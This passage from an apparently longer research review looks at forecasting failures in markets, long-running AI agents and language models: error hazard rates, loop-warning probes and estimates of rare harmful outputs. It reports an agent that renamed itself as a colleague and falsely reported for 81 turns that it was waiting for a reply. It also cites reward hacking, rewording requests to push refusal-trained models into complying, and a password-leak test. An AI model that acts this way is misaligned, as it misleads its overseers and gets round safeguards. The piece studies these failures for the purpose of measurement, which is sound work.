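Autocorrelation is unlikely to be informative here. If prices took weeks to return to normal after a shock, traders could profit by betting on the return, and their bets would speed it up. Nothing similar speeds up a lake's recovery. Markets may still have tipping points, but the lack of slowing removes the main tool that ecologists would use to find them.

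### When traders believe the forecast

The evacuation of Brienz had no effect on when the rock fell, but investors escape a crash by selling, which pushes prices down. Sornette and Johansen describe three possible outcomes of publishing a correct crash forecast. If nobody believes it, the crash happens as predicted, and critics call the forecast lucky. If everybody believes it, they panic and cause the crash. If just enough people believe it and sell early, the bubble deflates without a crash and the forecast turns out wrong.

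A warning could also delay a crash. Cautious selling might slow the rise in prices without ending it, so the bubble would take longer to become unstable. A government might also respond to the warning by propping up the market.

Jiang and colleagues argue that their forecasts need not have such effects. In their theory, investors who know t_c can rationally stay in the market because the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash. But this works only if the crash is uncertain, so the theory rules out a crash date that is both certain and public. If everyone knew that the market would crash on 1 October, they would sell on 30 September. The crash would then come on 30 September, so they would sell on the 29th, and so on back to the present. Johansen and colleagues recognise this, and say that their model would fail if there were no chance of reaching t_c without a crash.

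The same assumption means that nobody should be able to profit, on average, from knowing t_c. Feigenbaum says that trying to do so within the model is like trying to invent a perpetual motion machine. Sornette and Johansen nevertheless report a 400 percent profit in two weeks from betting on a fall in October 1997. One successful bet could be luck, but regular profits would be evidence for the forecasts and against the theory behind them.

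Real traders are also unlikely to react as calmly as those in the model. Wei-Xing Zhou, one of the Shanghai forecasters, told *New Scientist* that the predictions would probably affect prices if enough investors acted on them (quoted in Baez's second post). The press had reported the July forecast before the index fell. The forecast probably had little influence on a market of that size, but no one can know how the index would have moved in August 2009 without it.

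Slow credit warnings have a similar problem. If a regulator restrains lending after a warning and no crisis follows, the warning looks like a false alarm even if it prevented the crisis. The 40 percent figure comes from decades when regulators mostly did not act on such warnings, so it may stop being accurate if they start to. Sealing a forecast, as Sornette's group did, allows a fair test because the forecast can't influence the outcome, but it also prevents anyone from using the warning in time.

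## AI agents: how errors build up over a long task

An AI agent is a language model that does a task in many steps. It takes an action, such as running a program or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Researchers can give an agent the same task dozens of times and label every step afterwards, which they can't do with a market or a glacier. They still disagree about whether an agent's hazard rate rises or falls during a task.

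### Independent errors and the half-life

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing an N-step task is then p^N. That chance falls below one half at 69 steps if p is 99 percent, and at 693 steps if p is 99.9 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of this model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that had given AI agents 170 tasks in software and related fields and recorded how long people needed for each. METR summarises an agent by its 50 percent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In Ord's model, the agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need, so

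S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the human completion time and h is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model implies that the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

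In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull formula, which engineers use for ageing parts, to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every agent, which suggests that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The following month, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

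The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50 percent horizon. If that horizon is one hour:

| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

The absurd horizon of 0.04 seconds shows how far these curves extrapolate beyond the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, as Ord points out, gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

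### A falling curve without a falling hazard

METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't follow an agent through a single task. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The agent then completes 64 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of three-hour tasks. The hazard rate calculated from this hypothetical curve starts at 0.55 per hour and drops to 0.16 by three hours, even though each task's hazard stays constant. The rate drops because the agent fails nearly all the hard three-hour tasks, so its successes at that length are mostly on easy ones.

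Ord raised this possibility in 2025 to explain why people's success rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard would imply. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to the agents too, because any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

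Repeated runs of the same task might. Let Z be the difficulty of a task, and suppose the total hazard over a task of length t is Z·t^k, where k now describes what happens within a task. One run succeeds with probability exp(−Z·t^k). If the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z·t^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)^k)

If the time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two successes on one-hour tasks should be as common as one success on a two-hour task. The equivalent single task should be 3.2 hours long if k is 0.6, and 1.4 hours long if k is 2.

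Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any agent. For the strongest agents, the median estimate of k was about 2.6 in one release and 1.9 in the other, which suggests a rising hazard. In the first release, the result held for all five of the strongest agents even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, to exclude faults shared by runs launched together. In the second, it disappeared when he left out tasks for which human completion times had been estimated rather than measured.

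The test also assumes that a two-hour task is no harder per minute than a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, k can exceed 1 without any rise in the hazard during a run. So Ord probably abandoned the constant hazard too soon, at least as a description of a single task. The Weibull curve is still reasonable for estimating how an agent will do on a mixed batch of tasks, but it doesn't show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone after its first few hours.

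### Errors within a single run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. The software and computer-use runs also had a label for every step.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
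|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The independent-error model would give the same figure in both columns. These results are compatible with Hamilton's curve because they describe successive steps within a run, while his curve describes tasks of different lengths.

But a mixture of good and bad runs could also produce much of this pattern. If steps within each run were independent, with an error rate of 45 percent in a tenth of runs and 0.5 percent in the rest, the next step would be wrong about 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 41 percent after a wrong one. A wrong step would then be a sign of a bad run without causing the next mistake.

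Rahman and colleagues also have evidence that errors cause further errors. They used two language models to classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. The two models' classifications agreed only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall is what one would expect if errors build on one another.

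Without an error message to prompt them, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1 percent of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A supervisor who has seen no failure three hours into a run therefore can't take much comfort from a falling hazard rate, because the run may already have failed without any visible sign.

In a simpler experiment, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) measured the hazard within runs directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* describes how they gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward immediately instead of waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs, about 6 percent took the small reward at the first step and 18 percent had taken it by the end, so the average hazard at later steps was below 1 percent. The hazard therefore fell after the first step, but the runs came from eight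 models, some of which took the small reward mostly at the beginning. Each step also offered the same choice, so there was no work that an early error could spoil.

### The contamination model

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an early error can spoil a run long before it ends. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

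A simple model can represent such runs with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. A run starts clean. At each step, an error contaminates a clean run with probability q. At each later step, the agent repairs the contaminated run with probability r, the run fails with probability b, or it stays contaminated. The contamination is the latent failure, and b determines how long it stays hidden.

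Let C be the probability that a run is clean and D the probability that it is contaminated. From one step to the next,

C → (1 − q)C + rD

D → qC + (1 − r − b)D

With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the model gives these results:

| Repair rate r | Not yet failed after 100 steps | Share of those that are contaminated | Hazard per step by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 57% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 26% | 1.3% |
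| 0.10 | 44% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 5% | 0.3% |

If errors are repaired at rate r and cause failure at rate b, each error has probability b/(r + b) of ending the run. With b at 0.05, raising r from zero to 0.25 reduces the share of errors that eventually end the run from all of them to one in six. If the agent makes errors at rate q, the hazard settles at roughly q·b/(r + b), so an agent that repairs more of its errors can last much longer even if it makes them as often as before.

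The model also helps explain how Zhao and Hamilton could both be right about their own data. A clean run can't fail at its next step, so the hazard starts at zero. Without repair, the hazard reaches 1.1 percent by step 10 and 2.5 percent by step 50, even though q and b stay constant. A curve of success against task length could still fall if it combines tasks with different error and repair rates.

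An agent can reach the end of a task without failing and still produce a bad result. If a task ends at step 100 and any remaining contamination spoils the result, the success rate is 5 percent without repair and 58 percent with r at 0.25. The silent endings that Rahman and colleagues found suggest that many real runs finish with a spoiled result.

Even someone who knew all three rates exactly could not predict the moment of failure very well. With r at 0.25, one run in twenty fails within about 14 steps, half fail within about 150, and one in twenty lasts beyond 650. Seeing the contamination would help, but it gives less warning of failure when the agent is better at repair. An episode of contamination lasts 1/(r + b) steps on average, which is 20 steps without repair and just over 3 with r at 0.25.

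### How well agents repair errors

These rates are illustrative, and it is doubtful that they stay constant. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits similar models to agent traces, warns that their output is meaningful only if tests of fit support the assumption that the next step depends on the current state alone.

Errors seem to get harder to repair as they get older. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a test in which six computer-use agents resumed their own failed runs at different distances from the original error, without being told that anything was wrong. As the distance grew, GPT 5.5's rate of recognising the error rose from 16.2 to 21.0 percent of runs, but its success rate within three attempts fell from 25.5 to 18.9 percent. Claude's recognition rate rose from 18.8 to 27.3 percent, while its success rate fell from 7.7 percent to zero. All these runs had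 already failed once, so the figures understate how often agents repair errors in general.

Recognising an error helped little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6 percent of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2 percent when it didn't. Many agents identified a problem but repaired only part of the damage or none of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs annotated by a language model. The original fault typically occurred 18 percent of the way through a run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, but in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on that evidence.

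Agents may do no better by recovering from some of their errors than by recovering from none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6 percent where they recovered from none, and 18.0 percent where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably have both more recoveries and more successes, so the higher success rate after full recovery overstates the benefit of repair. Still, the figures fit a model in which one unrecovered error is enough to make a run fail.

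The repair rate r also depends on the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved 72 percent of their tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of their tasks. Adding a good test to a project may therefore raise r more than switching to a better model.

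The contamination model doesn't cover failures that build up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. About 43 percent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied were of this kind, and they have no specific step of contamination for a forecaster to find.

### Signs of failure in agent traces

An agent's trace is the record of its reasoning, actions and results. Many researchers have tried to predict failure from traces during a run, and some report an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why such scores can be misleading.

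In one dataset, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another task in only one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 on these 20 runs without using the traces. The same method got an AUC of 0.945 on a large set of software tasks. But it can't distinguish a run that will fail from a run of the same task that will succeed, so its AUC within each task is 0.5.

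Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same agent, and tested failure predictors on tasks that were not in the training data. Early in a run, the AUC was only 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. For a group of older, weaker models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, it stayed at chance throughout. Across 17 models, the failures of stronger ones were generally harder to predict, as one would expect if those models repair the obvious errors. In a replay of recorded runs, stopping doubtful runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when the AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

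Some of the published warning signs are easy to interpret but come late. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) look for runs in which the agent states that something conflicts with its plan and then carries on without resolving it. In one example, the task specified that nothing in a network could influence a certain variable. The agent's analysis found two influences, drawn as arrows pointing to that variable, and the agent simply reversed the arrows.

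A language model searched 44 traces for this pattern. It flagged 15 of the 28 failed runs (54 percent) and one of the 16 successful runs (6 percent). On a second agent, it flagged 35 percent of failed runs and 18 percent of successful ones, a difference that could easily have been chance. A simple count of words such as "however" and "wait" separated the first agent's failed runs from its successful ones about as well. Pandya and colleagues did not check the flags against human judgment, so they can't be sure that the detector finds the pattern they defined. The first flag in a failed run typically came 83 to 84 percent of the way through, when little of the run was left to save.

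In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) look for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They date the onset to the first sharp rise in the entropy of the agent's last few tool calls, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over different tools. The most capable models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19 percent of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to more ambitious strategies. The measure can miss an agent that repeats the same call, because the entropy is then zero, so it might never have flagged the agent waiting for Alex Turner.

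Signs of uncertainty in the model's output also seem to come late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that in long research tasks, these signs clearly separate failed runs from successful ones only near the end, and it recommends using the final step's confidence to decide whether to try again. *TRACER* (2026) reports much earlier detection, with a combined risk score that detected 68 to 97 percent of one model's failures within the first fifth of the run. But these are detection rates across different tasks, and such early alarms could mostly reflect how hard the task is.

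*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) provides the best evidence against this pessimism. Gill and colleagues represent each run as a path through a space of actions and results, and find that successful and failed runs of the same task separate with an AUC of up to 0.95, which task difficulty can't explain. However, each predictor behind this figure was specific to one task and required other runs of that task with known outcomes. They also trained a general model that needs only a few examples and works on new tasks, and used it to cut the computing needed to train an agent by up to 47 percent. Training is a favourable setting because the agent attempts each task many times. For a task that an agent attempts only once, the much weaker results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues are probably the better guide.

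### Self-repair and critical slowing down

An agent losing its ability to repair errors resembles a lake that recovers more and more slowly, and the resemblance is partly mathematical. For a sequence of steps that are either right or wrong, the lag-1 autocorrelation is the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one minus the chance of a wrong step after a right one. The figures from Rahman and colleagues give 0.37 for software and 0.53 for computer use. In the contamination model, if we ignore failures, the autocorrelation of the contaminated state is 1 − q − r. If r falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the autocorrelation rises from 0.72 to 0.92, much as it would in a system approaching a fold.

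But the contamination model has no tipping point. As r falls to zero, the hazard rises smoothly to a limit set by q and b. Repair is also all or nothing, unlike the gradual return of a ball rolling back into a valley. A contaminated run is more like an engine part with a crack that the next inspection may find, but that doesn't heal on its own.

A real tipping point can appear if errors breed. Let n be the average number of unrepaired errors in a run, and suppose each one gives rise to new errors at rate g. Then

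dn/dt = q − (r − g)n

If r is greater than g, the average number of errors settles at q/(r − g), and the run recovers from an extra error at the rate r − g. As r falls towards g, the recovery rate falls to zero and the average number of errors grows without limit. With q at 0.03 and g at 0.05, lowering r from 0.25 to 0.10 cuts the recovery rate from 0.20 to 0.05 and raises the average number of errors from 0.15 to 0.6. In this case, falling self-repair is a true analogue of critical slowing down. The growing share of inherited mistakes suggests that g is above zero in real agents, but it doesn't show how close g is to r.

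Critical slowing down would mean that an agent becomes worse at repairing fresh errors as the run goes on. The finding that old errors are harder to repair does not show whether this happens, because it shows only that repair depends on the age of the error. An agent may also fail more often for a different reason, such as when errors start doing irreversible damage sooner, which raises b without changing r. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) makes a similar distinction for physical systems, between slower recovery within a state and easier escape from it.

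*Human Values Matter* (2026) applies the same indicator, lag-1 autocorrelation, to simulated societies of AI agents with different values. It treats a reading of 0.985 in one society as a sign that it is closer to a tipping point than another at 0.958. This is weak evidence, since a single reading doesn't show how close a lake is to tipping either.

A better test would be to insert the same small error at step 20 of some runs and step 200 of others, and count how many steps the agent takes to repair it. Zhao recommends a related experiment, with repeated runs of the same task cut off at different lengths. Researchers would need many runs, because with q at 0.03 an agent makes only about three errors of its own in 100 clean steps, too few to estimate a repair rate during a single run. An operator could use the result to decide how long a task to give that kind of agent, but not to predict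 the step at which a particular run will fail.

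## Language models: warning before a response fails and forecasting rare failures

An agent's run can contain hundreds of responses, and a language model writes each one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A response can be fine for a thousand tokens and then go wrong, so one forecasting problem is to warn before that happens. Some failures are so rare that developers may never see one in testing, so another problem is to predict how many times people will use the model before the first one appears.

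### Repetition loops in three models

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase or pattern until they reach their length limit. These loops are useful for studying timing because researchers can mark the token where each one begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses these loops to try out PREWARN, a procedure that scores an alarm by when it sounds relative to the start of the failure.

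The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered mathematics, code, medical reasoning and general instructions. Another language model identified the loops and marked where each began, and people then checked its labels on the test responses. These reviewers moved the starting point in 8 to 26 percent of the loops they confirmed, depending on which of the three models produced them, so where a loop began was sometimes debatable even in hindsight. In the main test set, 3 to 9 percent of responses looped.

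The alarms came from probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity at each token into a score between 0 and 1. De Negri and colleagues trained them to score high from 256 tokens before a loop onwards. The alarm sounds at the first token whose score reaches a threshold. They fixed each threshold in advance, on separate responses, so that at most 5 percent of healthy responses would set it off. These are the results for the basic probes:

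| Model | AUC | First alarm before the loop | The same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

A more elaborate probe, which needs extra computing during the response, gave a median warning of up to 232 tokens on Apertus, but on Mistral its median alarm still came after the loop had begun. A lead of 172 tokens, or about 130 words, is enough for a program to stop the response and start again, though De Negri and colleagues have not yet tried this.

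Most of the alarms would be false. Among 1,000 Apertus responses like those in the test, about 32 would loop, and the basic probe would warn of 21 of them. It would also raise an alarm in about 54 responses that would not loop. That may be acceptable if restarting a response takes little compute.

The warnings also depended on familiar prompts. On prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, the basic probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop, but they gave a warning before the loop began in only 20 and 12 percent of cases, respectively. The lead times on Apertus and Llama may also partly reflect response length. Loops in those models usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by tracking how long the response has run.

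### What the AUC misses

The AUCs in the table are nearly identical, although the probe for Mistral is usually late. This is because the AUC here compares the highest score each response reaches, and in a loop that score usually comes deep inside the repetition. Sounding an alarm earlier therefore does not raise the AUC.

De Negri and colleagues show that a warning can score well even when it comes too late to be useful. They tested a rule that ignores the text and flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. Its AUC was at least 0.998 on all three models, and it beat every probe on Llama and Mistral. But it typically flagged the response about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began, too late to stop it. The rule scores so well because they count repetition as a loop only if it lasts until the limit.

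Choosing a probe by its AUC is therefore risky. Across 27 probes for Apertus, the ranking by AUC agreed only weakly with the ranking by how many of the 256 tokens before a loop each probe flagged (Kendall's τ = 0.33). The ranking by flagged tokens on the validation responses predicted the ranking on the test responses much better (τ = 0.94).

The same problem occurs outside language models. De Negri and colleagues mention a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.87 over all predictions and 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47 over those made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, apparently because the model was detecting that suspicion.

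The probes also differ in what they predict. The basic probes for Apertus and Llama flag more tokens as a loop approaches, so they indicate to some extent how near it is. The elaborate probes add many flags more than a thousand tokens earlier. On Apertus, these early flags seem to indicate that the response will loop at some point, which is useful, but not when. On Mistral, flags become more common only once the loop has begun, and there may be little to detect before then. Simple counts of repeated text are similarly limited, because nothing has repeated until the loop completes its first cycle.

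### A formula for the tipping token

Probes have to learn from examples of failure, but the physicists Johnson and Huo (2025) have tried to calculate directly the token at which a response will fail. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* starts from the attention head, a component of language models that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. A head represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and takes a weighted average of the vectors so far. Tokens that match the latest one get more weight, and the weights always add up to 1.

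In their simplified model there is only one head, and the next token is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. (The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way.) Let A be the prompt, B a good token and D a bad one. After n good tokens the average is proportional to

e^(A·B)·A + n·e^(B·B)·B

The output tips when this has a larger dot product with D than with B. Solving for n gives

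n* = e^(A·B)·(A·B − A·D) / (e^(B·B)·(B·D − B·B))

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is the prompt's pull towards good output. The bottom is the pull towards bad output that each good token adds. If both are positive, the response starts well, but every good token dilutes the prompt's influence until the bad token wins. The number of good tokens is the slow variable here.

A good token can favour a bad one over itself if the bad token's vector points in roughly the same direction and is longer. Suppose A = (1.2, −1), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.5). Then n* is 4.6, so the model writes five good tokens and then tips. If the first number in D is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the model writes eleven good tokens before tipping. If that number is 1, it never tips. The predicted tipping point depends on the difference between nearly equal quantities, so slight errors in the vectors can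 change it a lot.

The formula is exact for a single head, so when Johnson and Huo (2025) predict a tip at token 10 and their simulation shows the same, the match only confirms the algebra. A real model has many heads in many layers, with other processing between them. To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo treat the whole network as a single effective head and replace individual tokens with the average vectors of whole phrases, such as six saying the Earth is round and six saying it is flat.

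Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested this version on six small models with three prompts each, plus a factual control. They scored whether the formula correctly predicted if bad output would come immediately or after some good output. They left out two of the 18 cases as too close to the boundary, and the formula was right in 15 of the other 16. Over all 18, they count it as right in 16, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. The test therefore gives some evidence that these vectors show which way a response will go, but very little that the formula can predict the token at which the output turns bad.

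The token-level check was also not very independent of the prediction. Johnson and Huo let the model write one token before making the prediction, then dated the observed tip to the first step at which the same kind of dot product favoured bad output. They also had another language model judge whole sentences by their meaning. The two measures agreed in 16 of 18 cases on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, because the dot-product measure counts "The Earth is not flat" as a statement that the Earth is flat.

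In a later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extend the theory to many layers and find that extra layers preserve more of the prompt and so delay the tip. Their rule correctly separates immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases. But six of the seven models are the same as before, and the seventh, with 12 billion parameters, contributes only three cases. The explicit formula still assumes one head per layer and ignores token order. Commercial chatbots are larger, have had extensive safety training and usually choose tokens partly at random. Nobody outside the companies can read the vectors needed to test the formula on these chatbots.

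### The first failure comes after about 1/p uses

Suppose each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of uses up to and including the first failure. The first use always happens. With probability 1 − p it succeeds, and the wait starts again. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

If p, the chance that any one use fails, is one in a million, the first failure comes after a million uses on average. There is a 5 percent chance that it comes within the first 51,000 uses and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 3 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with this failure rate would produce about one harmful output a day if it received a million queries daily.

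Developers learn little from ordinary testing about probabilities this small. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is about e^(−pn), which is 5 percent when p = 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

The probability also varies greatly from one query to another. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

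Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. An answer that the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method gave similar estimates to sampling the original model directly, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

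In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, without access to a model's internals. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a fifth of those produce one that exceeds the limit, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long output. But their prompts are artificial, and changing the model that generates them changes the estimates. They warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

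### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

These methods measure the risk of queries that a developer already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the risk of queries that nobody has sent yet. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

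ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a larger set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the justification. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume their scores belong to this type.

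The straight line has a simple consequence. Write p as 10 to a negative power. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the power by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The power has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
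|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

In this example, a developer can expect about 2.4 billion queries before the first one that produces the behaviour at least half the time. If the factor were 0.7 instead of two thirds, the number would be about 25 billion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of sizes and models, this fell to 72 percent, with a typical error of a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other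 ways of giving the same information.

They also forecast how often queries would exceed a fixed probability when none had done so in testing. This comes closer to forecasting a date, because if one query in n exceeds that probability, the first should arrive after about n queries. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, so a forecast of a million queries could easily mean 170,000 or 6 million. That is still far more informative than a test that found no such queries.

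The results were worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One reason is that the tail may not be straight, and another is that a small test can miss a whole kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred, which a line fitted to the other prompts cannot predict.

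Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches what happens in the deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about three. Without a safeguard, this kind of training can backfire. In one run, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

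### From uses to days

To turn a number of uses into a calendar date, a forecaster also has to predict how much people will use the model. A failure expected after 100 million uses is 100 days away at a million uses a day. If daily use starts at that rate and doubles every 50 days, the failure is 63 days away. The model may change before then, because developers often replace it or change its instructions, and the forecaster then has to measure p again.

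*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well failure rates can be forecast across such a change. The researchers, at OpenAI, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the failures. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rates after release.

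The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a type of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, so the first case could be expected after about 2,800 responses instead of 59,000. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were usually more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

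The largest errors in this study came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behaved, rather than from changes in users. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the study measured rates of known behaviours in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and simulating conversations one by one can't measure failures much rarer than one in the number of conversations sampled. A small group of new users with unusual requests could prompt the first catastrophic response while barely changing the rates of common behaviours.

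Deliberate attacks make the calculation even less reliable, because an attacker doesn't pick queries at random. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make the new versions more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of complying with one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance of complying with the most successful rewording. An attacker would need about 1.1 million attempts on average with the original request, but at most about 130 by cycling through the 25 rewordings. An attacker who learns from each refusal might need even fewer.

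Jones and colleagues did not test their method against attackers who adapt or users who change. They suggest running it continuously after release and using the highest probabilities seen so far to estimate how close the model is to failing and how much longer it can run at low risk. The data would then include new kinds of users, but an attacker who finds a working query within a hundred attempts could still succeed before the next update.

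## Weakening human oversight: what accumulates and what could be measured

Updating a forecast after a model's release works only if somebody notices the failures. Checking for failures can weaken gradually while everything still seems to work, so this weakening is itself a possible latent failure. Some researchers think that many small losses of human control across a society could add up to a catastrophe.

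### Small losses and a missing threshold

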